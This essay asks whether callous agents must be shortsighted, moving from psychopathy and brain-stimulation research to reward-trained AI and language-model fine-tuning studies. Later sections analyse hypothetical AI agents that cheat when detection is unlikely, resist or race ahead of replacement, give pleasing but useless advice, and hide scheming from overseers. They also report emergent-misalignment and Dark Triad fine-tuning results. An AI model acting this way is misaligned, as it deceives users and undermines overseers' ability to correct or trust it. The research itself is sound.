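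Because the two factors of Hare's checklist are only loosely correlated, it is also possible for callous people to plan ahead, though the research on Machiavellianism could not establish how common such people are.

A defender of the single deficit might say that these planners don't care about their future selves. A man might spend ten years ruining an enemy without caring what his own life will be like afterwards. This is possible, but then the deficit no longer predicts short-termism. Someone who reliably passes up small immediate gains for a larger one ten years away is not shortsighted, whatever he feels about his older self.

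Cholbi accepts that people can have one concern without the other, since egotists lack empathy but look after their own long-term interests, and a self-denying saint might care about everyone except himself. In his view, a lack of exogenous empathy is enough to produce both callousness and imprudence, but each can also have other causes. His theory therefore allows for callous people who plan ahead, but this also makes it harder to test. Researchers would need to measure exogenous empathy without relying on whether a person was already known to be callous and reckless.

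### Disrupting the temporoparietal junction

Brain stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. In two studies, Soutschek, Ruff and colleagues (2016, *Brain stimulation reveals crucial role of overcoming self-centeredness in self-control*) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the temporoparietal junction, a brain region important for understanding other people's perspectives. Scientific American reported that participants became less likely to share money and more inclined to take cash immediately than to wait for a larger sum. They also seemed less able to take the perspective of another person or of their future selves.

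Such an experiment is better evidence than a correlation between generosity and patience, because the same upbringing or genes could make a person both generous and patient. In a University of Zurich press release, Soutschek suggested that the junction may represent a person's future self as if it were another person.

Four years later, most of the same team tested patience again. Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues (2020), in *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, recruited 60 volunteers with an average age of 23. Half of them received 40 seconds of pulses over the right temporoparietal junction and the other half, the control group, received them over the top of the head. Before and after the pulses, they chose repeatedly between 10 Swiss francs today and 10 to 20 francs after a delay of one to 180 days. The experimenters paid each person according to one randomly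 selected choice. They fitted the answers to

V = A / (1 + kD)^s

which adds a parameter, s, to the usual discounting formula. Raising s mainly affects long delays. With k at 0.01 per day, raising s from 1 to 1.3 reduces the value of 20 francs in five days from 19.0 to 18.8, but the value of 20 francs in 180 days falls from 7.1 to 5.2.

Disrupting the junction increased s relative to the control group (r = 0.23, one-tailed p = 0.04) but did not reliably change k. The researchers found no significant effect with two simpler discounting formulas, which fitted the choices less well. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible in a replication, but a two-tailed test would have given a p of about 0.07.

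The effect was also probably smaller than before. The researchers had calculated that 28 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in their earlier study. This implies that the earlier difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation, whereas an r of 0.23 corresponds to about half. If the true difference is half a standard deviation, an experiment with 30 people per group would detect it slightly more than half the time.

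To find out why patience changed, the experimenters also asked the volunteers whether events were in the past or the future, as seen from either the present or eight years ahead. A student's Master's thesis, for example, might be in the future as seen from today but in the past as seen from eight years ahead. The control group got faster at judging future events relative to past ones, probably through practice. The group with the disrupted junction did not clearly improve, and the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.05).

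Volunteers who became slower at judging future events also tended to become less patient about long delays, but the correlation was only 0.17. With 60 independent people, the one-tailed p for that correlation would be about 0.10. The researchers report 0.03, so they may have counted each person more than once.

The 2020 experiment supports a role for the junction in patience. It did not measure generosity, so it does not replicate the finding that disrupting the junction affects both.

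### From understanding a viewpoint to caring about it

A smaller brain-imaging study, *Thinking about others and the future*, links patience to the ability to understand other people. About 25 participants judged what someone with a false belief would think, and also chose between immediate and delayed rewards. Those whose right temporoparietal junction responded more strongly during the belief judgements discounted delayed rewards less steeply. The region was also more active when people chose to wait than when they took the immediate reward.

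However, judging what someone believes does not require caring about them. Cholbi notes that psychopaths generally have a normal understanding of other people's mental states and are often skilled at manipulating people. If a fault in perspective-taking made them callous, they should also be bad at judging what others think.

A fault in the connection between understanding and valuing would fit psychopathy better. In the 2020 experiment, disrupting the junction weakened its connection with the striatum, a region involved in reward, when people considered the value of a delayed payment. Soutschek and colleagues note that other studies have found similar connections when people give money away. A psychopath might therefore know what his victim feels, and what prison will be like, without that knowledge affecting what he wants. Testing this would require comparing the connection in callous people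 who plan ahead with that in callous people who don't.

The disruption may also have affected patience through the system for impulse control. The researchers had expected the junction to work independently of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people resist immediate rewards, but value-related activity in that region also fell. If disrupting the junction makes people impatient by weakening impulse control, patience need not involve anything like sympathy for one's future self.

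The psychologist Hal Hershfield and his colleagues showed people pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and asked which pair best represented the relationship between their present and future selves. People who chose more overlap tended to discount future money less steeply and to have saved more. In other experiments, people who saw digitally aged images of themselves set aside more money for retirement in hypothetical decisions. The aged-image experiments are better evidence that feeling connected to their future selves affects people's patience, since having savings may itself make people feel more connected.

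But feeling connected to one's future self is different from caring about others. Hershfield and colleagues also found that people who felt less connected to their future selves were more willing to lie and cheat. This does not establish a link between the two, because impatience alone could explain the cheating, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What shared brain tissue would prove

These experiments moderately support the idea that generosity and patience depend on some of the same brain tissue in humans. The 2016 studies link the temporoparietal junction to both, but the later experiment confirms only the link to patience, and with a small effect. Even a well-replicated effect on both would not show that the brain performs the same operation in each case, because the pulses affect a whole patch of cortex, where neighbouring groups of cells could have different functions.

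To test for a shared computation, researchers could examine how delay and social distance combine. Suppose that the brain adds them on a single scale, so that a reward of A is worth

A / (1 + kD + mN)

where N is the social distance to the person who receives it and m is how steeply generosity falls with that distance. If kD and mN are both 1, a reward of 100 is worth 100 to the person deciding when he gets it now, 50 when he gets it later, 50 when a stranger gets it now, and 33 when the stranger gets it later. Delay therefore reduces the value of his own reward by half but the value of the stranger's by only a third. If the brain instead values the stranger's reward at half of his own and then discounts for delay separately, the stranger's later reward is worth 25. Delay then halves the value in both cases.

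In *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for*, teenagers chose between immediate rewards for themselves and delayed rewards for themselves, a friend or an unknown person. Longer delays had the strongest effect when the delayed reward was for themselves and the weakest when it was for the unknown person. A single scale predicts this, but so does separate discounting if the effect is measured in absolute terms, because a reward for a stranger has less value to lose. The two models differ in the proportion of value that delay removes, so an experiment to distinguish them would have to compare those proportions. The study also found different patterns of brain activity for different recipients, but this doesn't show which model is right.

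Necessity is a claim about every possible agent, so a single coherent counterexample is enough to refute it. Suppose an agent evaluates a plan by

V = Σ δ^t · [u(t) + a·w(t)]

where the sum runs over all future periods t, u(t) is the agent's own welfare, w(t) is other people's welfare, a is the weight it gives them, and δ is its discount factor. With a at 0 and δ at 0.99, the agent cares about nobody else and plans far ahead. With a at 1 and δ at 0.3, it cares about others as much as itself but is very impatient. Neither combination involves a contradiction.

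Kennett and Matthews could object that such an agent only calculates and doesn't respond to reasons as a person does. That might be a good reason to deny that it is a moral agent. But it would still choose larger, later gains over smaller, sooner ones, so it would not be shortsighted.

Such an agent would often need to understand other people's viewpoints to predict what they will do, as a successful swindler does. Understanding what someone wants doesn't require caring whether they get it, and the brain-stimulation experiments don't show otherwise.

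## Whether a reward-trained agent without care would be shortsighted

It is logically possible for an agent to care about nobody and still be patient, but that doesn't mean a real training process would produce one. Engineers train many artificial agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward over time. If this process tended to make uncaring agents impatient, they might show the recklessness seen in psychopathy as well as the callousness.

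### Two separate settings

Training aims to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period later, and so on. The discount factor γ plays the same role as δ did in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The reward function, which is the rule that turns events into rewards, determines what counts. The discount factor determines how much it counts when it comes later.

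Engineers can choose what an agent is rewarded for separately from its discount factor, γ, which sets how much future rewards count. A trading agent rewarded only for profit, with γ set at 0.99, would plan ahead even though it had no reason to care about anyone. A nursing robot rewarded for its patients' comfort, with γ set at 0.3, would skip a treatment that hurt today but helped next month.

Rewarding an agent for helping people does not guarantee that it will care about them, since it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanies the reward. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting its owner to notice it following the rules, so it could still break them in private. This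 problem concerns what the agent pursues and has no bearing on its discount factor, γ.

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one reader argued that selection made humans into good allies and that similar selection would probably work on machines. Byrnes replied that evolution shaped the human brain's reward function by trial and error over generations, whereas programmers normally write an artificial agent's reward function themselves. Developers do select among trained systems, keeping some and discarding others, but they have no obvious reason to favour callousness and haste together.

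### An agent that behaves well for a price

Consider an agent that gives no weight to other people and deals repeatedly with one partner. In each period it can collect 3 and keep the relationship, or take 10 and end it. Collecting 3 for ever is worth

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + ... = 3 / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Value of keeping the relationship | What the agent does when it can take 10 |
|---|---|---|
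| 0.5 | 6 | Takes the 10 |
| 0.7 | 10 | Either |
| 0.95 | 60 | Keeps the relationship |
| 0.99 | 300 | Keeps the relationship |

The agent takes the prize of 10 whenever its discount factor γ is below 0.7. When γ is 0.95, it treats its partner well until a single prize exceeds 60. It would make the same choices if its partner were a machine that gave the same rewards, though anyone who watched it turn down prizes of 10, 20 and 50 might conclude that it cared about its partner.

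A possible large prize can make such an agent more reliable until the prize comes. If each period brings a 1 per cent chance of a prize of 100, keeping the relationship is worth about 66 to the agent instead of 60, because it has to stay in the relationship to get the prize. It then turns down anything worth up to 66 but takes the 100. A more impatient agent would have revealed itself earlier by taking something smaller.

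Good behaviour also depends on the partner noticing a betrayal. If an agent with a γ of 0.95 can take 10 in every period until the partner catches it and ends the relationship, it does better by always cheating when the chance of being caught in each period is below about 12 per cent. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, raises this concern about very capable machines. He writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. If a superintelligence's honesty depended on imagining being caught, it would stop being honest, because it could find lies that nobody had a realistic chance of detecting.

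Byrnes also presents the opposing view. Some people try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, and nobody can win a fictional character's approval by deceiving it. If an AI took similar pride in its honesty, its conduct would not depend on whether it might be caught. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real. But the agent in the example has no such pride, so its patience protects the partner only while the partner can see what it does and respond.

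### Expecting replacement

Developers regularly replace AI systems with newer ones. Suppose the agent with a γ of 0.95 learns that it has a 30 per cent chance of being replaced after each period, and that it will receive nothing once replaced. It now discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, per period. This reduces the value of the relationship to about 9, so the agent takes the 10 immediately.

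This is the same calculation as for people in a dangerous place, except that the agent risks replacement instead of death. Its own discount factor is still 0.95, and nothing in its training has made it impatient. It would behave well again if the chance of replacement fell below about 26 per cent. At 30 per cent, even an agent with a γ of 1, which doesn't discount the future, would gain nothing by keeping the relationship, since 3 divided by 0.3 is 10. An agent's circumstances can therefore make it hasty without any inherited link between haste and callousness.

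The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the agent expects to be replaced. If it was never replaced during training, it has no experience of the loss and would have to infer the danger from what it knows about its situation.

The agent must also lose something by being replaced. Byrnes distinguishes goals that refer to the agent itself from "non-indexical" goals, which don't. An agent that wants a factory to produce steel loses nothing if a successor with the same goal takes over the factory and its customers. It should therefore ignore the 30 per cent and keep the relationship, which is still worth 60. An agent that values only what it receives itself should take the 10. A successor with a different goal would threaten what either agent values.

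Finally, the agent must be unable to prevent its replacement. Removing this danger would raise the value of the relationship from about 9 to 60, so a patient agent would give up as much as 51 to remove it. An agent with a γ of 0.5 would give up only about 1.4, because it cares little about later periods. Byrnes argues more generally that an agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal until the disease is cured, and so to resist changes to its goals. The threat of replacement may therefore make a patient agent hasty if it can't prevent replacement, and obstructive if it can. Obstruction could be worse than haste for the people who want to replace it.

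A machine could also have a lower hazard rate than any human if it had secure backups and no prospect of retirement. Another reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* observed that being almost immortal "let's you play different games". Such a machine could spend longer building a reputation and wait longer for a prize worth betraying people for.

Another 2026 exchange shows how risk aversion could produce haste in a dangerous situation. A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* recommended training AI systems to be risk-averse, an idea he took from the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Whatever its goals, such a system should prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power.

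Byrnes replied with an example in which people ask a risk-averse AI how to stop a rival AI that will otherwise soon destroy it. The AI has three options:

- It can rebel, which has an even chance of success.
- It can give honest advice, which people may reject.
- It can give pleasing advice that people will accept and that won't work. It then collects $500 before the rival destroys it.

The AI is certain to get the $500 only if it gives pleasing advice. The more strongly it prefers a sure $500 to a gamble, the less likely it is to rebel, but the more likely it is to take the money and let the disaster happen. The reader answered that people could let the AI carry out its plan itself, so it wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Byrnes objected that an AI with that much freedom could take whatever it wanted without risk. In his example, the AI takes the near gain because it is averse to risk, not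 because it discounts the future.

### Whether such agents would be ruthless by default

The example assumes that the agent lacks care. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that real agents of this kind would also lack it unless somebody found a way to put it in. He is mainly concerned with a hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which would learn from reward, estimate how good its situation is, and use a model of the world to plan.

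An AI that could found companies and run them for years, or invent new sciences, would not do so by acting at random. Byrnes thinks only two things could explain how it finds the right actions. One is imitation of people, to which he attributes most of the ability of today's language models. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. He thinks superintelligence would have to rely on consequentialism.

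Such a search considers every available means, including harmful ones. Byrnes says it turns the aim of making a person happy into maximising the probability that they are happy, which forcibly drugging them might achieve. It likewise turns a rule against lying into a rule against getting caught. He adds that people who built such systems before language models became dominant have seen them exploit any loophole in their objectives. Evolution prevented this behaviour in most humans by giving them social instincts, but nobody yet knows how to write equivalents for a machine.

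An AI can be ruthless in this sense and still care about people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and nothing else. It might strap everyone to a table and supply them with heroin. This AI cares about people's welfare as it understands it, but ignores their wishes. Care alone may therefore not be enough to prevent ruthlessness.

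Byrnes's argument also doesn't settle whether the agent would be patient. The AI he describes runs companies for years, so it is patient, but he assumes this when he asks what could explain such achievements. An agent that searched for whatever brings the most reward in the next minute would be just as indifferent to the means. It would steal from a shop's till, while a patient agent might buy the shop and defraud its suppliers ten years later. If Byrnes is right that powerful search makes an agent ruthless, it does so however heavily the agent discounts future reward.

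### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers doubted that imitation and consequentialism were the only possibilities. One expected developers to mix several kinds of reward, including some from other AI systems that judge whether behaviour is deceptive. Another thought that language models trained further with rewards might keep human-like goals while becoming better planners. Byrnes answered that he would have heard of any other approach with a plausible route to superintelligence. His answer is weak evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet, but it puts the burden on his critics to describe an alternative.

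A different objection was that ruthlessness is a poor long-term strategy. The reader who had compared training with natural selection wrote that he would fail badly if he exploited his friends whenever he could get away with it, because people are good at reading each other and a false story takes effort to keep up. Developers should find it even easier to detect an insincere machine, because they can watch everything it does, inspect its internal workings and test it in invented situations.

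Byrnes replied that keeping two stories apart is easy, since people do it when they discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks lying is tiring mainly for people who feel bad about it. A clever AI could work out what its overseers were looking for and behave accordingly. If developers corrected the system when it showed signs of scheming, they might only teach it to hide those signs.

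Both sides accept that a patient agent will behave well when it can't escape detection, but they disagree about whether detection can keep up with growing ability. The critic's own failure would also depend on how he went about exploiting his friends. An impatient agent would exploit them at every opportunity, whereas a patient one would let most opportunities pass.

Another reader suggested that cooperative agents would recognise ruthless ones and refuse to deal with them, so the ruthless ones would do damage but never gain control. Byrnes expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, so there would be no cooperative machines to refuse. He also pointed out that a ruthless AI would act cooperatively whenever that was to its advantage, unless the others could read its mind, in which case he accepts that the outcome might change. In the worked example, a partner who could read the agent's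 mind could leave before the prize of 100 arrived, so the agent could no longer profit by waiting for it.

Byrnes asks why evolution produced mostly caring people. If a ruthless planner can copy any strategy that works for a kind person, ruthless planners should have left more descendants. Part of his answer is that humans are not good enough at long-term planning to do this effectively. On that view, affection and guilt partly make up for poor foresight, as in the economic theories Mealey borrowed. A human without those feelings is therefore less protected from his own poor planning, while a machine that planned well would not need them for this purpose.

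### Human patience and the approval of others

Byrnes also has a theory of how people pursue distant goals. An eighteen-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years might sign up for a chemistry class today. Ordinary reinforcement learning would need a discount factor (γ) very close to 1 to produce this behavior. If an agent acted once a second, γ would have to be about 0.9999999985 for a reward 15 years away to keep half its value. The student has also never been a doctor, so no earlier reward for being one could have trained her to want it.

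Byrnes thinks the student studies because it feels good now. He proposes that the human brain produces an "approval reward" when people we like or admire think well of us, and also when we imagine that they would. The student is proud of her plan, and someone saving for a car enjoys telling friends about it. On this theory, much human patience is a response to an immediate social reward.

When a commenter asked whether sociopaths have a weak approval reward, Byrnes largely agreed and added that they also have a weak "sympathy reward", the pleasure of seeing friends happy. A person who got little satisfaction from other people's approval would have less reason to treat them well and less immediate reason to stick to a plan. Callousness and short-termism would then have a common cause, and could occur together without natural selection having favored the combination.

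Byrnes does not draw this conclusion, and some of his remarks count against it. He thinks sociopaths may be somewhat more inclined than other people to plan directly for outcomes, without needing approval for each step. A weak approval reward might therefore make one person abandon his plans and another pursue them coldly. The theory also rests on everyday examples. A man who secretly saves because he fears poverty seems to need no audience, though Byrnes could answer that the man imagines one.

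If the theory is right, the comparison with machines is less direct. Byrnes expects powerful AI to lack an approval reward by default and to choose its actions based on preferences about the future itself. Lacking an approval reward might make a human shortsighted, but it would not have that effect on such an AI, whose patience would never have depended on approval. An AI could still be built on the human pattern, with a discount factor (γ) near zero and a supervisor who rewarded each step for its contribution to a distant goal. That AI would follow long plans while the supervisor was present, but would pursue the most immediate reward after the supervisor left.

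### The psychopath analogy

Newspapers have often compared AI systems to psychopaths, sometimes in headlines that apply the word to all of them. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines what the two have in common to ask whether either can be morally or criminally responsible. She finds that AI systems and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and are good at finding means to their ends.

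Nerantzi limits the comparison to "subclinical" or "successful" psychopaths, who score very high on Factor 1 but only slightly above normal on Factor 2. They lack empathy and manipulate people, but they are not impulsive and can think strategically. She compares them to AI agents designed to achieve the best expected outcome for a given goal. The analogy therefore works only once she leaves out the shortsighted half of psychopathy. It doesn't support the idea that an uncaring machine would be impulsive, and it isn't evidence against it either, because she chose the type of psychopath to fit the type of machine.

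Even within these limits, the analogy is loose. Nerantzi notes that psychopaths are conscious humans who could in principle have felt guilt, whereas there is too little evidence to say that AI systems feel anything. Psychopaths can also reconsider their aims, while the agents she discusses pursue goals that somebody else has set. This last difference weakens her description of both as calculating their own interest, because an agent that manipulates a market to raise its owner's profits may be indifferent to everyone it harms without being selfish.

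Nerantzi recounts a case that might seem to show that an agent without feelings would be impatient. A businessman known as Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, had a brain tumour that damaged his frontal lobe. After surgery he was emotionally flat, couldn't choose between dates for an appointment, took irrational risks and had trouble waiting for rewards. Damasio thought that without emotion, Elliot could no longer value some options more than others.

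This suggests that humans need emotion to be patient, but a reward-trained agent chooses by estimating the future reward of each option and picking the option with the highest estimate. If damage or bad training made all the estimates equal, it would be as helpless as Elliot. A lack of compassion would not make them equal. Elliot's loss was also much broader than a lack of moral emotions, so we can learn little from his case about people who are callous but otherwise feel and want things normally.

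### Whether understanding people brings empathy with it

One critic of Byrnes's approach objects that people, the only example of human-level general intelligence, are mostly sociable. A machine that could outwit whole societies would need to understand deeply how people think and feel. In humans, that understanding is tied to empathy and moral awareness, and nobody has shown that engineers could build it without them.

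Psychopaths can generally tell what other people think without caring about them, which is evidence that understanding people doesn't require caring about them. Nerantzi also points to software that infers emotions from a face or voice. A customer-service program can detect anger and respond soothingly without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. But these examples don't fully answer the critic's objection. Psychopaths have human brains and grew up among people who mostly had empathy, and recognising an angry customer takes far less understanding than deceiving a government.

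If the critic is right, a machine that understood people well enough to manipulate them would probably have some empathy. This would be a reason to doubt that very capable machines will lack care, but it would not show that any that did lack it would be impatient.

If empathy and understanding people are entangled, a machine without empathy might misjudge how people would react, and its choices could look impatient. The agent in the worked example would take the 10 and lose a relationship worth 60 if it wrongly believed that its partner would forgive it. Joseph Cruz raised a similar problem for Mealey's sociopaths, who he thought would fail to foresee rage and revenge. The agent would still value the future as much as before, and it could correct its mistake about people by learning from the result.

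### Short episodes, low discount factors and poor planning

Reinforcement learning often takes place in episodes, such as a single game or assignment, and rewards after an episode ends do not count. In episodes of one period, the agent in the example would learn to take the 10 every time. In episodes of 20 periods, with a γ of 0.95, it would learn to collect 3 for 19 periods and take the 10 in the last. Developers can't be sure how either agent would behave in a relationship without a fixed end. The second might stay loyal for years, or it might betray its partner at the first sign that the end was near.

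A low discount factor has a more direct effect, but how shortsighted it makes the agent depends on how often the agent acts. At a γ of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away is worth half as much as an immediate one. Those 69 steps take just over a minute for an agent that acts every second, and about ten weeks for one that acts once a day. An engineer who assumes that 0.99 makes an agent patient could therefore build a very shortsighted one by having it act more often.

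An agent with a fixed discount factor would also have no reason, by its own standards, to become more patient. Unlike a person who plans to wait and then changes his mind, it would never see its plans fail through lack of self-control.

Developers might even make an AI impatient on purpose. Byrnes would like a future AI to work out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and explain the options to people. He thinks an AI that cared too much about the future would escape human control and act on its own conclusions, while one that cared too little would neglect the important questions. He tentatively believes that a level of concern between these could work, because some people seem to have it. A very low discount factor could limit the damage an uncaring agent did through long schemes, but it would also remove the agent's reason to protect a valuable relationship.

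An agent that plans poorly can also look impatient. If each step in its prediction has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and one error ruins the plan, a plan of 100 steps works only 37 per cent of the time. The agent should then prefer a certain reward of 40 now to a reward of 100 at the end of the plan, even with a γ of 1. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* warned that a long search tends to find plans that look excellent only because they exploit errors in the agent's model of the world. Agents that work well in reality need some way to avoid such plans, and a simple one is to prefer short plans.

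AI systems have quickly become better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Within a few years, the tasks that the best systems can complete in half of their attempts have gone from minutes to hours long.

The length of the tasks a system can complete measures its ability, not its patience. The system doesn't have to give up a smaller reward to finish a task, and it may take far less time than a person would. An agent with a γ of zero could complete a task of many hours if its training had rewarded every useful step, while a very patient agent could fail a ten-minute task because it didn't know how to do it. To measure patience, evaluators would have to give a system tasks it can reliably complete and let it choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. They would also have to vary what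 the system expects to happen to it before the larger reward arrives, because an agent might take the small reward only because it expects to be replaced by then.

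## Whether systems trained on human text could acquire the package

An artificial agent with no evolutionary history could still resemble a psychopath by learning from descriptions of people. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. To predict well, it has to learn which traits occur together in the people and characters it reads about. If callous characters are usually reckless too, later training that makes the model more callous may also make it more reckless.

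Suppose that the characters in a model's training text are divided as follows:

| | Hasty | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Callous | 4% | 1% |
| Caring | 19% | 76% |

A model that imitates these characters in proportion is hasty 23 per cent of the time. If further training makes it imitate only the callous ones, that rises to 80 per cent, although nobody trained it to be hasty. If the two figures for callous characters were swapped, the same training would leave the rate unchanged at 20 per cent. The result depends on how people write about callousness, which may differ from the loose correlation between callousness and haste in real people. Crime reports may over-represent reckless offenders, but fiction also has villains who plot for years.

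*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether a model can pick up traits in this way. The researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of texts) using only third-person stories about human characters. In some stories, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger. The characters' traits and habits could carry over to the model's behaviour as an assistant, even though the stories did not describe the assistant. An arbitrary pairing of traits in text may therefore be enough for a model to acquire them together.

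This route works through imitation, not through the reward-driven planning that Byrnes expects of superintelligence.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Because an innocent purpose prevented the wider effect, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write insecure code without one.

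In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of them, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

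Rates of misalignment vary with the model and the test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three fine-tuned models on 168 questions outside their training topics, each asked eight times. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the one trained on sports 27.3 per cent, and the one trained on finance 34.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters reached a rate of 40 per cent while almost always remaining coherent.

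Some of this training data is itself reckless. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports, and all three made models misaligned. If the traits come as a package, training a model on recklessness should also make it malicious. These results don't establish that, because giving dangerous advice already shows little concern for the person who receives it. Separating recklessness from lack of concern would require training a model to take risks that could harm only itself.

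The tests have a similar problem. About 14 per cent of Wang and colleagues' questions were about dangerous activities, such as scuba diving without training. A model that encourages a user to dive untrained shows indifference to the user, but this is little evidence of how the model would weigh its own later rewards.

### Learned characters and rival explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to "misaligned personas" that the model learns in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these personas because they make the bad advice more likely, and the model also takes on their other habits.

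To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature, named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Other influential features concerned sarcasm, so the model had not simply acquired the character of a psychopath.

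Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features. Strengthening individual features in four publicly available models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and repeatedly found stories of villains, domination and harmful acts. Dominating others often takes planning, so a model that imitates these villains might become callous without becoming hasty.

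*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which suggests that erosion isn't the whole explanation. But Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so erosion and taking on a character may both contribute. If erosion were the only cause, a model could lose its apparent concern for users without taking on a character, and we would have no particular reason to expect haste as well.

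Training text about AI seems to matter less. *Alignment Pretraining* compared four models whose pretraining handled discussion of AI differently. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. This fits the view that the relevant characters come from writing about people, though erosion of safety training could also explain it.

### Pushing models towards dark traits

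Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models on psychopathic traits directly. In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, they fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on human personality questionnaires, treating the most extreme answer to each item as correct. The psychopathy set had at most 64 items, and the Machiavellianism set only 36. They then tested the models on a different Dark Triad questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, and on moral dilemmas.

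| Average across models | No fine-tuning | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Machiavellianism score | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| Accepts harm that no common moral view would justify | 22% | 50% | 54% |

Training models on either psychopathy or Machiavellianism raised their scores on the other trait. The models trained on psychopathy are weak evidence about the package, because the questionnaire they learned from, the Self-Report Psychopathy scale, already covers an erratic lifestyle. The Machiavellian models are better evidence, because their training mainly concerned manipulation and cynicism, yet they scored even higher on psychopathy. But that score combines callousness and recklessness, so callousness alone could explain the rise.

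Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, found that some dark traits can also increase without others. They strengthened three internal features of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, for manipulation, disregard for social expectations, and acting without consequences. The model's callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73 out of 5, while its score for understanding other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. In short scenarios, it was more likely to exploit a colleague's mistake, but no more likely to let a colleague take the blame or to hide a car's fault from its buyer.

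Berg and Lulla also report that the model lied no more often than before in a game where it advised another player. This is weak evidence, because the game seems unable to detect deceitfulness. The model gave the same answers in the game when a prompt told it to be a ruthless manipulator. Yet that prompt raised its average across the twelve scenarios to 4.83 out of 5, which is possible only if it also chose deception in those scenarios. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the game's two options, the model still recommended the same one.

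On its own, the feature for acting without consequences made the model somewhat more callous and aggressive. Its label may suggest short-termism, but it could equally describe someone who expects to go unpunished, and such a person may be very patient.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) provides the clearest hint that a model could acquire the package. It reports personality tests of a model trained on unsafe behaviour, with and without an invented word in its instructions that triggered the behaviour. With the word, all three Dark Triad scores rose almost to the maximum, and conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline, fell. But neuroticism also rose, and a cold, fearless psychopath should not be anxious. The model may have become the opposite of a good assistant in most respects, in which case callousness and poor self-discipline appeared together only because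 developers train assistants to have neither.

### How models trade present against future rewards

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured language models' patience with the standard 27-choice discounting questionnaire. The models' discount rates, k, were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for the human control group. At 0.005, a payment of 100 in 30 days is worth about 87 now, and at 0.013 about 72. Ordinary language models therefore seem more patient than people, at least on this questionnaire.

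This patience is unstable. Reasoning step by step made one small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient. The researchers also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. They sometimes added a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. Even then, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Some of the strongest commercial models chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases.

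Someone who discounts the future should become more willing to wait as the later reward grows or the delay shortens. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not follow this pattern. A discount rate (k) fitted to those choices would therefore not describe a stable preference.

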